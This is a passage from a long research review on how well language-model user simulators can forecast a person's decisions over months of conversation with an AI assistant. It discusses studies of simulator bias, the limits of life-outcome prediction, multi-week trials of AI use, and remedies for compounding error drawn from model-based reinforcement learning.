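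Zhou and colleagues also combined six comparisons with people into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour, such as politeness and how much information the user gives at once, and the other two cover task success and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The part of the index called "error reaction" counts features such as emotional words and changes of approach throughout the conversation, whether or not the agent has just made an error. The index is therefore better evidence of how simulators generally behave than of how they react.

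*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that, on 18 of the retail tasks, an agent's success rates with simulated users and with people in the United States differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The simulated rates were too low on some tasks and too high on others. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

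Some of this pattern may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They counted a task among the hardest if the agent failed all five simulated attempts, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. The agent might well have done better on a sixth simulated attempt too.

*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether simulators adapt to a different assistant. Paid participants shopped for clothes with either a helpful agent or a deliberately confusing one. The researchers built two simulators using only the conversations with the helpful agent. One looked up similar conversations before writing each message, and the other was further trained on the conversations. With the confusing agent, the first was closer to real shoppers than a simulator with only a prompt on 10 of 11 measures, and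 the second was closer on 9. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in Google's shorter account of the work, report that the prompted simulator stayed unnaturally polite and patient.

Yet none of the simulators could pass as human. A classifier trained to recognise simulated conversations gave theirs an average probability of 0.004 of being real. Adapting like a person is evidently a different skill from sounding like one. However, the conversations averaged fewer than four turns, so the test covers only first reactions to a bad assistant, not what happens after weeks with one.

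### When the assistant changes who is being simulated

A language model given the same profile can simulate a different person depending on the assistant. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the model uses the conversation to fill in whatever the profile leaves out. With the same profile, it may simulate a serious athlete when a health coach talks in technical terms, and someone who rarely exercises when the coach keeps things simple.

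Suppose the woman's profile doesn't mention savings. The simulator gives her savings in 80% of runs with an assistant that encourages her to quit, and in 30% with a cautious assistant. Suppose also that women with savings quit 60% of the time and women without savings 20%, whatever the assistant says. The simulated woman would then quit in 52% of runs with the first assistant and 32% with the second. This 20-point difference looks like an effect of the assistant's advice, but it arises only because the simulator played a woman with savings more often with the first assistant.

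Lin and colleagues suggest checking for this by asking simulated people about things the assistant couldn't have changed, such as their race. If the answers differ between assistants, the simulated populations differ too. The team found such differences in several families of models. A researcher could ask the woman how much she had saved before the first conversation.

Training can cause a related problem. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) considers simulators trained with labels, such as "ends up frustrated", that somebody added after reading the whole conversation. Such a label partly describes the assistant in that conversation, which may have caused the frustration. In the paper's example, customers buy one product 80% of the time when an assistant recommends it, and another 20% of the time. The assistant in the training conversations recommended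 both equally often, so half of its customers bought something. A new assistant that always recommends the first product should sell to 80%, but the simulator still has only half of its customers buy, because it fixes who will buy before the assistant says anything.

They also prove that the problem can get worse with every turn. To correct such a simulation for a new assistant, a researcher would have to weight each simulated conversation, and the variance of these weights after T turns is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1, where η is the smallest variance that any single turn contributes. If η is 1%, the variance is at least 1.7 after 100 turns and about 60 million after 1,800. The bound holds only if every turn contributes at least η, which seems unlikely over 90 days of ordinary chat, but it shows why a label such as "eventually quit" would be a poor way to control a long simulation of the woman.

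### Errors in the same direction

A wrong reaction matters more over a long conversation if it is always in the same direction. In the earlier example of the woman's leaning on a 10-point scale, every turn added an error of 0.01 points in the same direction. If each error were equally likely to go in either direction, most would cancel. The typical total error after n turns would then be 0.01 × √n if nothing fades, and it would level off at about 0.01/√(1 − g²) if the carry-over g is below 1.

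After 1,800 turns, the two kinds of error come to:

| Carry-over per turn (g) | Always the same direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 points, more than the scale allows | 0.42 points |
| 0.99 | 1.0 points | 0.07 points |
| 0.9 | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |

Many of the errors above are biased in a particular direction. The twins in PRISM-X were too flattering, Chen's simulated parents were too interested after a pitch, and Luna objected too often when the assistant agreed with it. An assistant with a consistent manner would trigger the same error day after day.

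Suppose the assistant comments on the woman's plans once a day for 90 days, and she objects at the average rates Huang found. She would object about 7 times to an assistant that always endorsed her plans and about 18 times to one that always challenged them. In Luna's simulation, she would object about 24 times to either assistant. Repeating the simulation a thousand times would give a more precise estimate of Luna's average, but would not bring it closer to the rates Huang found.

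Some shared errors cancel when researchers compare assistants. If a simulator is equally too polite to two assistants, it may still rank them correctly, which could partly explain why the PRISM-X twins did so well overall. But Luna's pushback was about 7 points too high after challenges and 19 after endorsements, so a comparison between an assistant that challenges and one that endorses would still be wrong. Over 90 days, the two assistants would also lead the simulated woman into different conversations, so an error that was equal on the first day might not stay equal.

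## Can a person's conclusions after months with an AI be predicted?

Even a simulator with none of the biases described so far, which gave exactly the right probability to every message the woman might send, could get her conclusion wrong. If she could live the 90 days many times over, small accidents might lead her to leave her job in 60% of the repeats and stay in 40%. A perfect simulator would also have her leave in 60% of its runs. A single run would match her real decision only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Someone who knew the exact probabilities and always predicted that she would leave would still be wrong 40% of the time.

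### Model error and real unpredictability

A wrong prediction can therefore come from a bad model or from a person whose future was still open. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, separate the two with a standard formula. Let Y be the outcome, X everything the predictor knows about a person, and f(X) the prediction. Then

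average of (Y − f(X))² = average variance of Y given X + average of (E[Y | X] − f(X))².

The variance term is the irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes differ among people who look identical to the predictor. A better model cannot reduce it. The last term is the learning error, the gap between the predictions and the true average outcomes for those people, which more training data or a better method can reduce.

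If 60% of women who match the profile leave, and leaving counts as 1 and staying as 0, the irreducible error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This is the average squared error of a perfect simulator, which puts the chance of leaving at 60%. A simulator that puts it at 70% has an average squared error of 0.25. One woman's decision can't show which simulator is better. Even with 400 women, the difference between the two scores would be only about twice its standard error.

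"Irreducible" is slightly misleading, because the amount of irreducible error depends on X. Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that any claim about unpredictability holds only for a given set of information. In the earlier example, women with savings quit 60% of the time and women without savings 20%. If half of them have savings and the profile doesn't mention it, the irreducible error is 0.24. Adding that fact to the profile lowers the error to 0.20. Later events, such as the rival firm's call on day 41, still add to the irreducible error of any forecast made on day 1.

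### Eight runs of the same market

Researchers have rerun a small market, which nobody can do with the woman's 90 days. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers placed the others at random in eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with zero downloads.

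The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. Some difference would arise just because different people visited each world, so they also split the group that saw no download counts into random halves, 1,000 times, and compared the halves. Songs' shares differed more between the worlds than between the halves. In a second experiment, which listed songs in order of popularity and so made the counts harder to ignore, shares differed even more between worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

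A song's small early lead, partly due to chance, attracted more downloads, which increased the lead. The same thing could happen within one conversation. Suppose each day's talk leans towards leaving or towards staying, and the chance that it leans towards leaving equals the share of earlier days that did, counting one imaginary day of each at the start. This is a version of a textbook model called Pólya's urn. After 90 days, every total from 0 to 90 "leaving" days is equally likely, so even someone who knew the rule perfectly could not predict on day 1 where she would end up. Yet within any one run the share hardly changes after the first few weeks, so her conclusion would look inevitable afterwards. Salganik and colleagues similarly note that hit songs seem predictable in retrospect.

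The woman is probably more stable than the urn, because her mortgage and temperament limit where she can end up, much as quality limited where the songs could. The experiment also studied crowds influencing one another, which is quite different from one person influencing herself through a chat history.

There is some evidence of path dependence in individuals, though. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 944 people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience by text with either an AI or a human stranger, assigned at random. Immediately afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect may fade with time. But if a randomly assigned five-minute conversation can shift people's stated choice by that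 much, chance events early in a 90-day conversation could plausibly matter too.

### Thousands of facts about a family

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much rich data about a person helps predict their life outcomes. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams of researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and age 9. The teams also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict them for the other half. The outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit", the household's material hardship and eviction, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training.

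The organisers scored predictions with R², which is 0 for a method no better than predicting the average for everybody and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, including job loss. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is 11% smaller than if the average were predicted for everybody, and 0.05 means 2.5% smaller. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others.

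The teams' predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and every team missed badly on some of the same families. This could happen even if those families' outcomes were predictable. The hardest cases were mostly people far from the average, such as children with very high or low grades, and any cautious method that predicts near the average will miss all of them. The teams also had the same limited training data, so part of their common error may be learning error.

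Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to look for the causes. They chose many of the children because the best algorithm had been badly wrong about them. For a boy they call Charles, it predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, and he reported 1.75. Charles went to school online, and in the term being measured he had moved from the family dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His mother found out, and his grades recovered. Another child, Bella, did badly after her father died. Charles's move and the death of Bella's father both happened after the last survey the algorithms could use. The researchers also found missing facts that mattered in particular cases, but no short list of extra questions that would have improved predictions for everyone.

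The woman's case should be easier in some ways. Her horizon is 90 days, while the teams predicted six years ahead, and her own words on day 1 are probably better evidence of her plans than a survey of a nine-year-old's household is of grades at 15. The teams' methods also date from 2017, before modern language models. Charles's basement still shows the risk of measuring an outcome at a single moment. If someone asks the woman for her conclusion on day 90, after a terrible week, she might give an answer she would take back on day 97.

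### How well models know one person

Before simulating 90 days of a person, a model should be able to answer a single question as that person would. Park and colleagues (2024) built language-model agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, in a study now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that the agents reproduced people's answers to a long-running American survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. Agents given only demographic facts reached about 70%.

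The 85% is the agent's rate of agreement with people's answers divided by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, an agent with that score agrees with them on 68%. This adjustment is fair because no model should have to predict an answer that the person would change within two weeks for no particular reason. But a later study shows that the ratio can make a weak model look strong.

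*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. A language model received all of a person's earlier answers and answered the new questions in that person's place. The researchers defined accuracy as one minus the average distance between the model's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's full range. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between the model's answers and the participants' answers across people.

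| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An earlier study of the same pool of people found an accuracy of 72%, or 88% of people's own consistency, which puts that consistency at about 82%. The new questions may have a different ceiling. If it were the same, though, the full twins would score 91% of it, a model that knew nothing about the person 90%, and random answers 77%. On this measure, then, a relative accuracy of 88% is much less impressive than it sounds. (Park's survey measure is different, so the 77% doesn't carry over, and his interviews did add 15 points to what demographics alone achieved.)

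The correlation is more informative about individuals. At a correlation of 0.20, when two people's twins give different answers, the person whose twin scores higher also scores higher only about 56% of the time. Peng and colleagues note that Park's team reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure just by reproducing popular opinions, but to predict the woman, it has to capture where she differs from other people.

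The twins weren't very good at predicting averages either. Their mean answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean, about the error you would expect from asking only eight to ten real people.

All of these tests concern a person who stays roughly the same. A consistency ceiling, whether measured over two weeks or within a single sitting as in PRISM-X, shows how much of an answer is noise, but not how three months of conversation would affect someone's views. A simulator could match the woman's views perfectly on day 1 and still be wrong about what changes them.

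### What weeks with an AI do to people

Trials lasting several weeks give some idea of the changes a simulator would have to predict. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that recruited 1,400 Americans and analysed 1,364. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations with an AI about personal matters, including career decisions. The AI affirmed the views of one group, stayed neutral with the second and challenged the third. A fourth group had no AI conversations.

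By the end, people with the flattering AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one. They were also more inclined to ask the AI for advice relative to close friends or family, with a gap between the two 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than in the neutral group. They reported stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice but didn't feel more certain of their views, and the flattery had no detectable effect on their intellectual humility.

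Both measured shifts are about 0.2 standard deviations. For satisfaction, people within a group typically differed from their group's average by about 0.95 points, five times the effect of the flattery. If the scores follow bell curves, the two groups overlap by 92%, and which AI somebody used explains about 1% of the variance between people. A simulator could predict the group effect exactly and still provide almost no information about how satisfied the woman would be.

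An average effect of 0.2 could also hide strong reactions in opposite directions. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the main effects depended on people's social networks, agreeableness or prior trust in AI advice. People may still have reacted differently, but including these three facts in a profile wouldn't help much. The AI also kept no memory between conversations, so any build-up over the three weeks had to happen in the person. The woman's assistant keeps the whole record, so its effect on her could be larger.

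In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose by 11.6 points among people given personal topics and 9.5 points among those who chose their own, but fell by 1.2 points among those given impersonal topics. Because these conditions were assigned at random, this is good evidence that what people talk about affects the change.

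The reported test statistic implies that the net rise of 6.5 points came from roughly 17% of participants switching to AI and 11% switching away from it, though some of them may have just answered inconsistently. Even a forecaster who predicted the average rise perfectly would still have to work out who switched and in which direction. Someone who predicted that nobody would change would be right about 72% of people.

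Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with an AI that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Their rate of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, although a chart caption in the paper gives the starting rate as 23.0%. The researchers measured agreement by searching the transcripts for phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense", so the rise shows a change in how people talked to the AI, which may or may not reflect a change in what they believed.

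Agreeing with this AI was also sensible, because the researchers had removed the news items it got wrong. More worryingly, when participants judged new items alone right after the conversation, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. But the study had no group without AI, so tiredness or harder items could explain some of that drop. Accuracy at the start of each session fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance.

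The team also read each person's written comments from weeks 0 and 4 and sorted the participants into five types. Eighteen came to trust the AI more, 14 became more passive, 8 grew more sceptical, 12 were positive throughout and 15 kept relying on themselves. So people's attitudes developed differently even though they used the same AI for the same task. However, the sorting looks unreliable, because the paper uses the same two comments by one participant to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

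Some individual differences seem predictable. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of it converged on their views of those companions, which strongly predicted how they saw the new chatbot. The novelty wore off and people returned to something like their usual opinion, as they would if disturbances to their views fade over time. If that holds more widely, the woman's past opinion of AI assistants might be a decent guide to her opinion of this one on day 90. The same reasoning doesn't extend to whether she leaves her job, because she has no usual answer to return to.

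### Simulations that last for days or months

Researchers have begun to build tests closer in length to the woman's conversation. The longest with real people is OmniBehavior, which Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*. It contains 2.12 million interactions by 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou over three months, including watching, searching, commenting, buying and talking to customer service. A model uses a user's profile and real history to predict what the user does next in a given situation.

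The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an overall score of 44.55. In a sample of 180 purchases and similar decisions, the team traced more than 60% to something that had happened over three days earlier, but giving models more than about 32,000 tokens of history didn't reliably improve their predictions. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may use long histories better.

The models overestimated how often people would act, were too positive and polite, and made users too similar to each other, a pattern the researchers call a "positive average person". A simulator with this bias would be most wrong about unusual people. It could also make 90-day conclusions look more predictable than they are, because simulated women who resemble each other will tend to reach the same conclusion.

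But OmniBehavior is a teacher-forced test, so an error on one day can't affect the next. In *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) let errors accumulate, though over a much shorter time. They filmed a shared office for a working week and labelled people's activities, such as using a computer, talking or eating. They then simulated an eight-hour day for the five people they had observed most, and each simulated activity became part of the history for the next.

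The team compared six ways of informing the simulator, including descriptions that the five people wrote of themselves. Statistics on when people did things and what they did next produced the most realistic overall mix of activities, but they also split the day into too many short episodes and made each person's days too similar to one another. Group-level agreement sometimes hid errors about individuals, much as it did with TRACER's customers. Because the study covered only five people in one office, it is mainly useful as a demonstration of how to measure a simulator's accuracy.

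Gong and colleagues ran their simulator, E2Sim, for 60 days. Compared with four simpler methods, it produced more storylines that an evaluating model judged meaningful and fewer near-duplicate actions. The researchers state that their scores measure coherence within the simulated world, not fidelity to real people, and they had no real person's 60 days to compare the simulation with.

One of their design choices shows how much the two goals can differ. In early runs, the model kept choosing good outcomes even when instructed to consider setbacks, so projects finished far too quickly. The team now has it list several possible outcomes and picks one at random, with equal chances. This makes setbacks more common in the simulated life, but the odds depend on what the model lists. If it lists three ways for the woman's talk with her manager to go well and one way to go badly, the talk has a 75%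 chance of going well, whatever her manager is like.

None of these studies ran a simulation of a particular person for months and then compared its conclusion with what that person really concluded. Each of the nearest ones has some of the necessary parts:

| Study | Length | Runs on its own output? | Compared with the same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniBehavior | Three months | No | Yes, on their next actions |
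| Cheng and colleagues | Eight hours | Yes | Yes, on patterns of office activity |
| E2Sim | 60 days | Yes | No |
| PRISM-X | About five turns | Yes | Yes, on their rankings of AI models |

PRISM-X is the only one of the four that compares people's judgements after talking to an AI, and its twins were only slightly better than guessing after five turns. Given this result, the weak correlations for digital twins, and the large differences between people in the longer trials, current simulators are unlikely to predict one woman's decision after 1,800 turns much more accurately than the general rate for women like her would. Predicting the average change in a large group looks more realistic, provided the simulator responds correctly to the assistant.

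A direct test would need several hundred people who were starting to discuss a real decision with an assistant. Researchers would write down each person's profile on day 1, run many 90-day simulations of that person, and record the share that ended in each conclusion. On day 90 they would ask the real people what they had concluded. If the simulator's probabilities were accurate, about 60% of the people it gave a 60% chance of reaching a particular conclusion would have reached it.

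That check alone is too easy, because a simulator that predicted the general rate for everybody would pass it. The simulator's squared error should also be lower than the error from using the general rate or from asking people on day 1 how likely they are to leave. If the simulator is no more accurate than the woman's own guess, simulating 1,800 turns has not improved the forecast.

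## What keeps a long simulation closer to the person?

Most remedies for compounding error come from robotics and games, where a learned model simulates a machine. Some shorten the simulation, some train the model to recover from its own mistakes, and others correct the simulation with new information while it runs. Researchers have tried only a few of these remedies on simulated people, mostly in short conversations.

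### Starting from real moments

A branched rollout starts from a situation that really occurred and runs for only a few steps. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, built an algorithm around this idea, called model-based policy optimization (MBPO), and tested it on simulated robots. It repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts in its environment, and the algorithm records every state it reaches.
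2. A group of neural networks learns from these records to predict the next state and reward.
3. The algorithm picks recorded states at random and runs the learned model for k steps from each one.
4. The robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions, trains on the simulated steps.

Many short rollouts can replace a few long ones. Together they can cover a task of 1,000 steps, but if each rollout lasts k steps, no error has more than k steps to grow. On a task with a hopping robot, the best results came from lengthening the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still accurate enough to use but trained the robot less well, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate.

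Very short branches mostly reflect the older policy that produced the recorded states, while longer branches reflect the new policy better but add model error. Under Janner and colleagues' bound, simulating even one step helps only if the model's error per step is smaller than the difference between the two policies. With a model error of 1%, a policy difference of 2% and a discount γ of 0.99, the best branch length is 69 steps.

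In the woman's case, the assistant is the policy. Someone with her real transcripts from an old assistant could start a separate simulation from each morning in them and run it for 20 turns with a new assistant. If the simulator's largest one-step error is 1%, the guaranteed overlap is 82% for each day, compared with practically nothing for all 1,800 turns. But the simulated woman on day 60 would still have spent the previous two months with the old assistant, so 90 one-day simulations would miss any effects of the new one that build up across days.

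Short branches can also distort training. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that when branches shrink to zero length, the learned policy chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. An assistant trained only on its scores in one-day simulations could likewise learn to please the woman today in ways that leave her worse off on day 90.

### Stopping when the models disagree

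A fixed rollout length is too short where the model is good and too long where it is bad. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that learns how much error builds up from each starting point and gives long rollouts less weight where the error is large. In a maze where the model was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth, the algorithm beat both a fixed-length version and a method without a model. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) applied a similar idea to MBPO's branches.

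*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* removes the fixed limit on rollout length. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 models on the same recorded data and uses one of them to run each rollout, starting from a recorded moment. At every step, it compares the predictions of all 100 models, and it stops the rollout when they differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. In 21 of 23 tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, the longest quarter of rollouts lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task.

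Stopping rollouts earlier, at a threshold that 10% of the real data exceeded, cut the average score on one set of 12 tasks from 80.1 to 22.5. The reason is specific to training agents. When a rollout stops, the algorithm has to estimate all the later rewards, and these estimates tend to be far too high. Longer rollouts rely on them less. The result is good evidence that long rollouts can be useful for training, but weaker evidence that their paths stay accurate for hundreds of steps.

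The method also takes a lot of computing power, and using 5 models instead of 100 lowered the score on the same tasks to 65.9. Even with 100, NEUBAY's average was below its best competitor's on all four sets of tasks, and it was usually weaker when the data covered a narrow range of behaviour.

For the woman, a developer could train several simulators and stop the simulation when they give very different probabilities for her next message. This would probably catch unfamiliar situations, but not errors that all the simulators share. If they all come from the same chat model and make her too agreeable, their predictions could stay similar for all 90 days. If the simulation stops on day 12, the developer still doesn't know what she will conclude on day 90.

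### Taking fewer steps

Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, avoid feeding predicted states back into the model. They train a separate function to predict the state after each number of actions, from one to H. Every function starts from the real first state and receives the whole sequence of actions. The predicted state after three actions helps to choose the fourth, but no function starts from it.

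In the paper's bound on the error in the total score, an ordinary one-step model's error at step h counts another H − h times, once for each remaining step. With the multi-step model, each function's error counts once. At H = 8, the longest horizon in the paper's tests of training with simulated rollouts, the multiplier on the main part of the bound falls from 28 to 7. Another part, which is usually smaller and reflects the difficulty of learning from longer action sequences, doesn't improve. The multi-step model matched or beat the one-step model in those tests, which used three simple control tasks.

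This would be awkward for a conversation. A developer would need 1,800 functions, and errors could still return through the assistant's replies, which depend on what the simulated woman has written.

In *Multi-timestep Models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues trained models to predict up to 100 steps ahead in one jump, in a task with a cart and a pole. Models with longer jumps generally predicted the distant future better. They also trained a one-step model only on its error two steps ahead, which made its short-range predictions worse but its long-range ones better. Training on errors at several distances, with less weight on the distant ones, worked best.

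A simulator of the woman could predict each day's summary from the previous day's, which takes 90 steps instead of 1,800. By the overlap bound, a turn-by-turn simulator with a 1% error per turn could lose up to 18% of its overlap in a day, so the daily simulator would have a better guarantee if its error per day were below 18%.

### Predicting the conclusion directly

The longest jump goes straight from her profile and first few days of chat to the probability that she leaves her job. It uses no simulated messages, so errors can't compound from one message to the next.

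The main difficulty is getting the data. A turn-by-turn simulator can learn from ordinary chat logs, and one woman's 90 days provide 1,800 examples. A direct model gets only one example from the same period, and only if somebody finds out what she concluded. The developer needs:

- many people who faced a similar decision
- records of their first few days, with nothing added after the outcome was known
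- each person's conclusion on day 90, including the conclusions of people who stopped using the assistant

A hundred women with similar profiles would be enough to estimate a 60% rate of leaving with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. But to compare two assistants with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%, the developer would need to randomly assign about 1,500 people to each. Every new assistant would require another group and 90 more days.

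The best argument for simulating the conversation is that a model trained to predict outcomes directly, using data from people who used old assistants, has no information about how a new assistant would affect the person. A simulator can at least respond to what the new assistant writes. To predict only what the person is likely to conclude with an existing assistant, direct prediction seems a better place to start. No study appears to have compared the two methods on the same people after months with an AI.

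### Learning to recover from mistakes

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) analyses a training method called hallucinated replay, which runs a model and the real environment side by side. The model receives its own last prediction, which may be wrong, and learns to predict the real environment's next state from it. This teaches the model to recover from its own mistakes.

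In one example game, a spaceship shoots at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves from side to side. The model receives only the current image, which doesn't show which way a centred bullseye will move next. Even the model with the lowest possible one-step error soon produces an image that could never occur in the game, and within a few steps the targets start to disappear. Another model makes the same one-step errors on real images but still makes reasonable predictions from its own faulty images, so it remains useful for planning.

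Talvitie also proved that this training can mislead a model when outcomes are random. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once and then never moves. Even with a perfect model, the real coin and the simulated coin will differ half the time. If the real coin shows heads and the simulated one tails, the training target is heads, so the model is penalised for correctly predicting that tails stays tails. The guarantees therefore cover only environments without randomness, and only actions chosen without looking at the current state.

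The woman's conversation meets neither condition. Suppose she is equally likely to accept or reject the advice to wait for her annual review. In the real conversation she accepts it, but the simulator has her reject it. Training on her real next message would then teach the simulator that people who have just rejected advice carry on as if they had accepted it. DAgger would instead require her to say what she would write after rejecting the advice, which she may not know.

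### Training on whole conversations

Chen and colleagues (TRACER) train a customer simulator on complete conversations. The simulator first learns to imitate real chats, then has eight conversations with a fixed assistant as each customer. Before each message, it writes a short rationale and a score for how interested the customer is.

Training rewards a simulated conversation if it ends with the same interest score as the real one and if the scores along the way follow a similar path. The simulated customer can lose interest over five turns where the real one took three, but training penalizes the difference in length. A message gets less credit if the scores from that point on are far from the real customer's.

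The simulator got 74.3% of outcomes right when Chen and colleagues removed the multi-turn part of this training, and 79.0% with it included. Including it also lowered the average error in conversion rates within groups of similar customers by about five percentage points. The gain is real but fairly modest, and the conversations had at most 15 turns. The simulator also ranked seven assistants by conversion rate almost as human role-players did, with a rank correlation of 0.955, although the role-players were only pretending to be customers.

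Talvitie notes that the coin problem affects any method that compares sample rollouts with what really happened, which includes TRACER's. If 60% of customers with a certain profile sign up, a simulator with exactly the right probability matches the real outcome only 52% of the time, as in the woman's case. A simulator that has all of them sign up matches it 60% of the time, so it gets a higher outcome reward. This training could make simulated people too predictable. TRACER's overall conversion rate is close to the real one, which could still happen if it made some customers certain to sign up and others certain not to.

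### Passing as a real customer

In the side-by-side test by Chen and colleagues, annotators also saw the customer's profile. They picked the real conversation 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the other came from the fully trained simulator, and more than 98% of the time when it came from general-purpose language models.

This shows that TRACER's conversations are believable, which matters if unnatural messages would make an assistant behave differently. But the annotators judged only whether some customer with that profile might have written the messages. A real transcript from someone else with the same profile would also pass, even if that person reached the opposite conclusion. TRACER passed while getting about one outcome in five wrong.

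Annotators who know the person would make the test harder to pass. The woman's sister might notice that she would never threaten to resign, even if a stranger found the threat convincing.

### Anchoring

Anchoring means restarting or correcting a simulation with fresh observations of the real person or environment. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it with language models trained to simulate text environments. One of these was WebShop, where an AI agent searches for a product and buys it. The agent shopped in the simulation, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real WebShop environment. They calculated

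consistency = success rate of replayed actions / success rate when the agent works in the real environment.

With GPT-4o as the agent, actions chosen in the simulation succeeded in 16.5% of tasks when replayed in the real environment. The agent succeeded in 29.4% when it worked in the real environment directly, so consistency, the ratio of the two rates, was 56%. Anchoring the simulation by starting it with real search results raised consistency to nearly 100%. In three more predictable environments, one of the simulators averaged over 90% without anchoring.

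A small amount of real information produced a large improvement, but WebShop is an especially favourable case. The simulator could not predict what a search would return, and the results presumably stayed valid for the rest of the task, but the woman's leaning on day 3 may be out of date by day 10. The consistency measure also compares only success rates, so the agent may have succeeded at different tasks in each case.

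Li and colleagues also found that more varied training data improved consistency with an unfamiliar agent. In simulated science tasks, consistency for GPT-4o mini rose from 49% to 81% when the training data came from four other agents instead of only GPT-4o, but average consistency for those four agents fell slightly, from 81% to 79%. A developer could similarly train a user simulator on conversations with several assistants.

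Anchoring could mean asking the woman every week how she feels about leaving and adjusting the simulation to match. But this can't improve a forecast made on day 1, because she hasn't given those answers yet. Her answers would also reflect the assistant she is really using. That could make a simulation of her with a different assistant less accurate, and it would make the simulated woman a less independent judge.

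### Records and reminders

A developer can also keep a record of the person's state outside the transcript. The woman's record might include her savings, her mother's dependence on her salary and her current leaning, with a date for each entry. The software would update the record after each turn and add it to the next prompt. A 500-token record would still fit in the prompt when 180,000 tokens of chat did not. But a mistake in the record could do more damage than a mistake in one message, because it would appear in every later prompt.

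There is little direct evidence on how well this works for simulated people. TRACER describes a customer's state with a very simple interest score, but Chen and colleagues don't report results without it, so its contribution is unclear.

There is better evidence for reminders. Leins and colleagues tested both the timing and the content of persona reminders in an experiment with simulated students. A fixed schedule reminded the model after messages 8, 16 and 24. An adaptive schedule reminded it whenever the rating of the student's symptoms had moved about 4.3 points, out of 54, from its starting level. Adaptive timing had no clear overall advantage, even though it typically led to four or five reminders instead of three. One likely reason is that it reacts only after the student has drifted.

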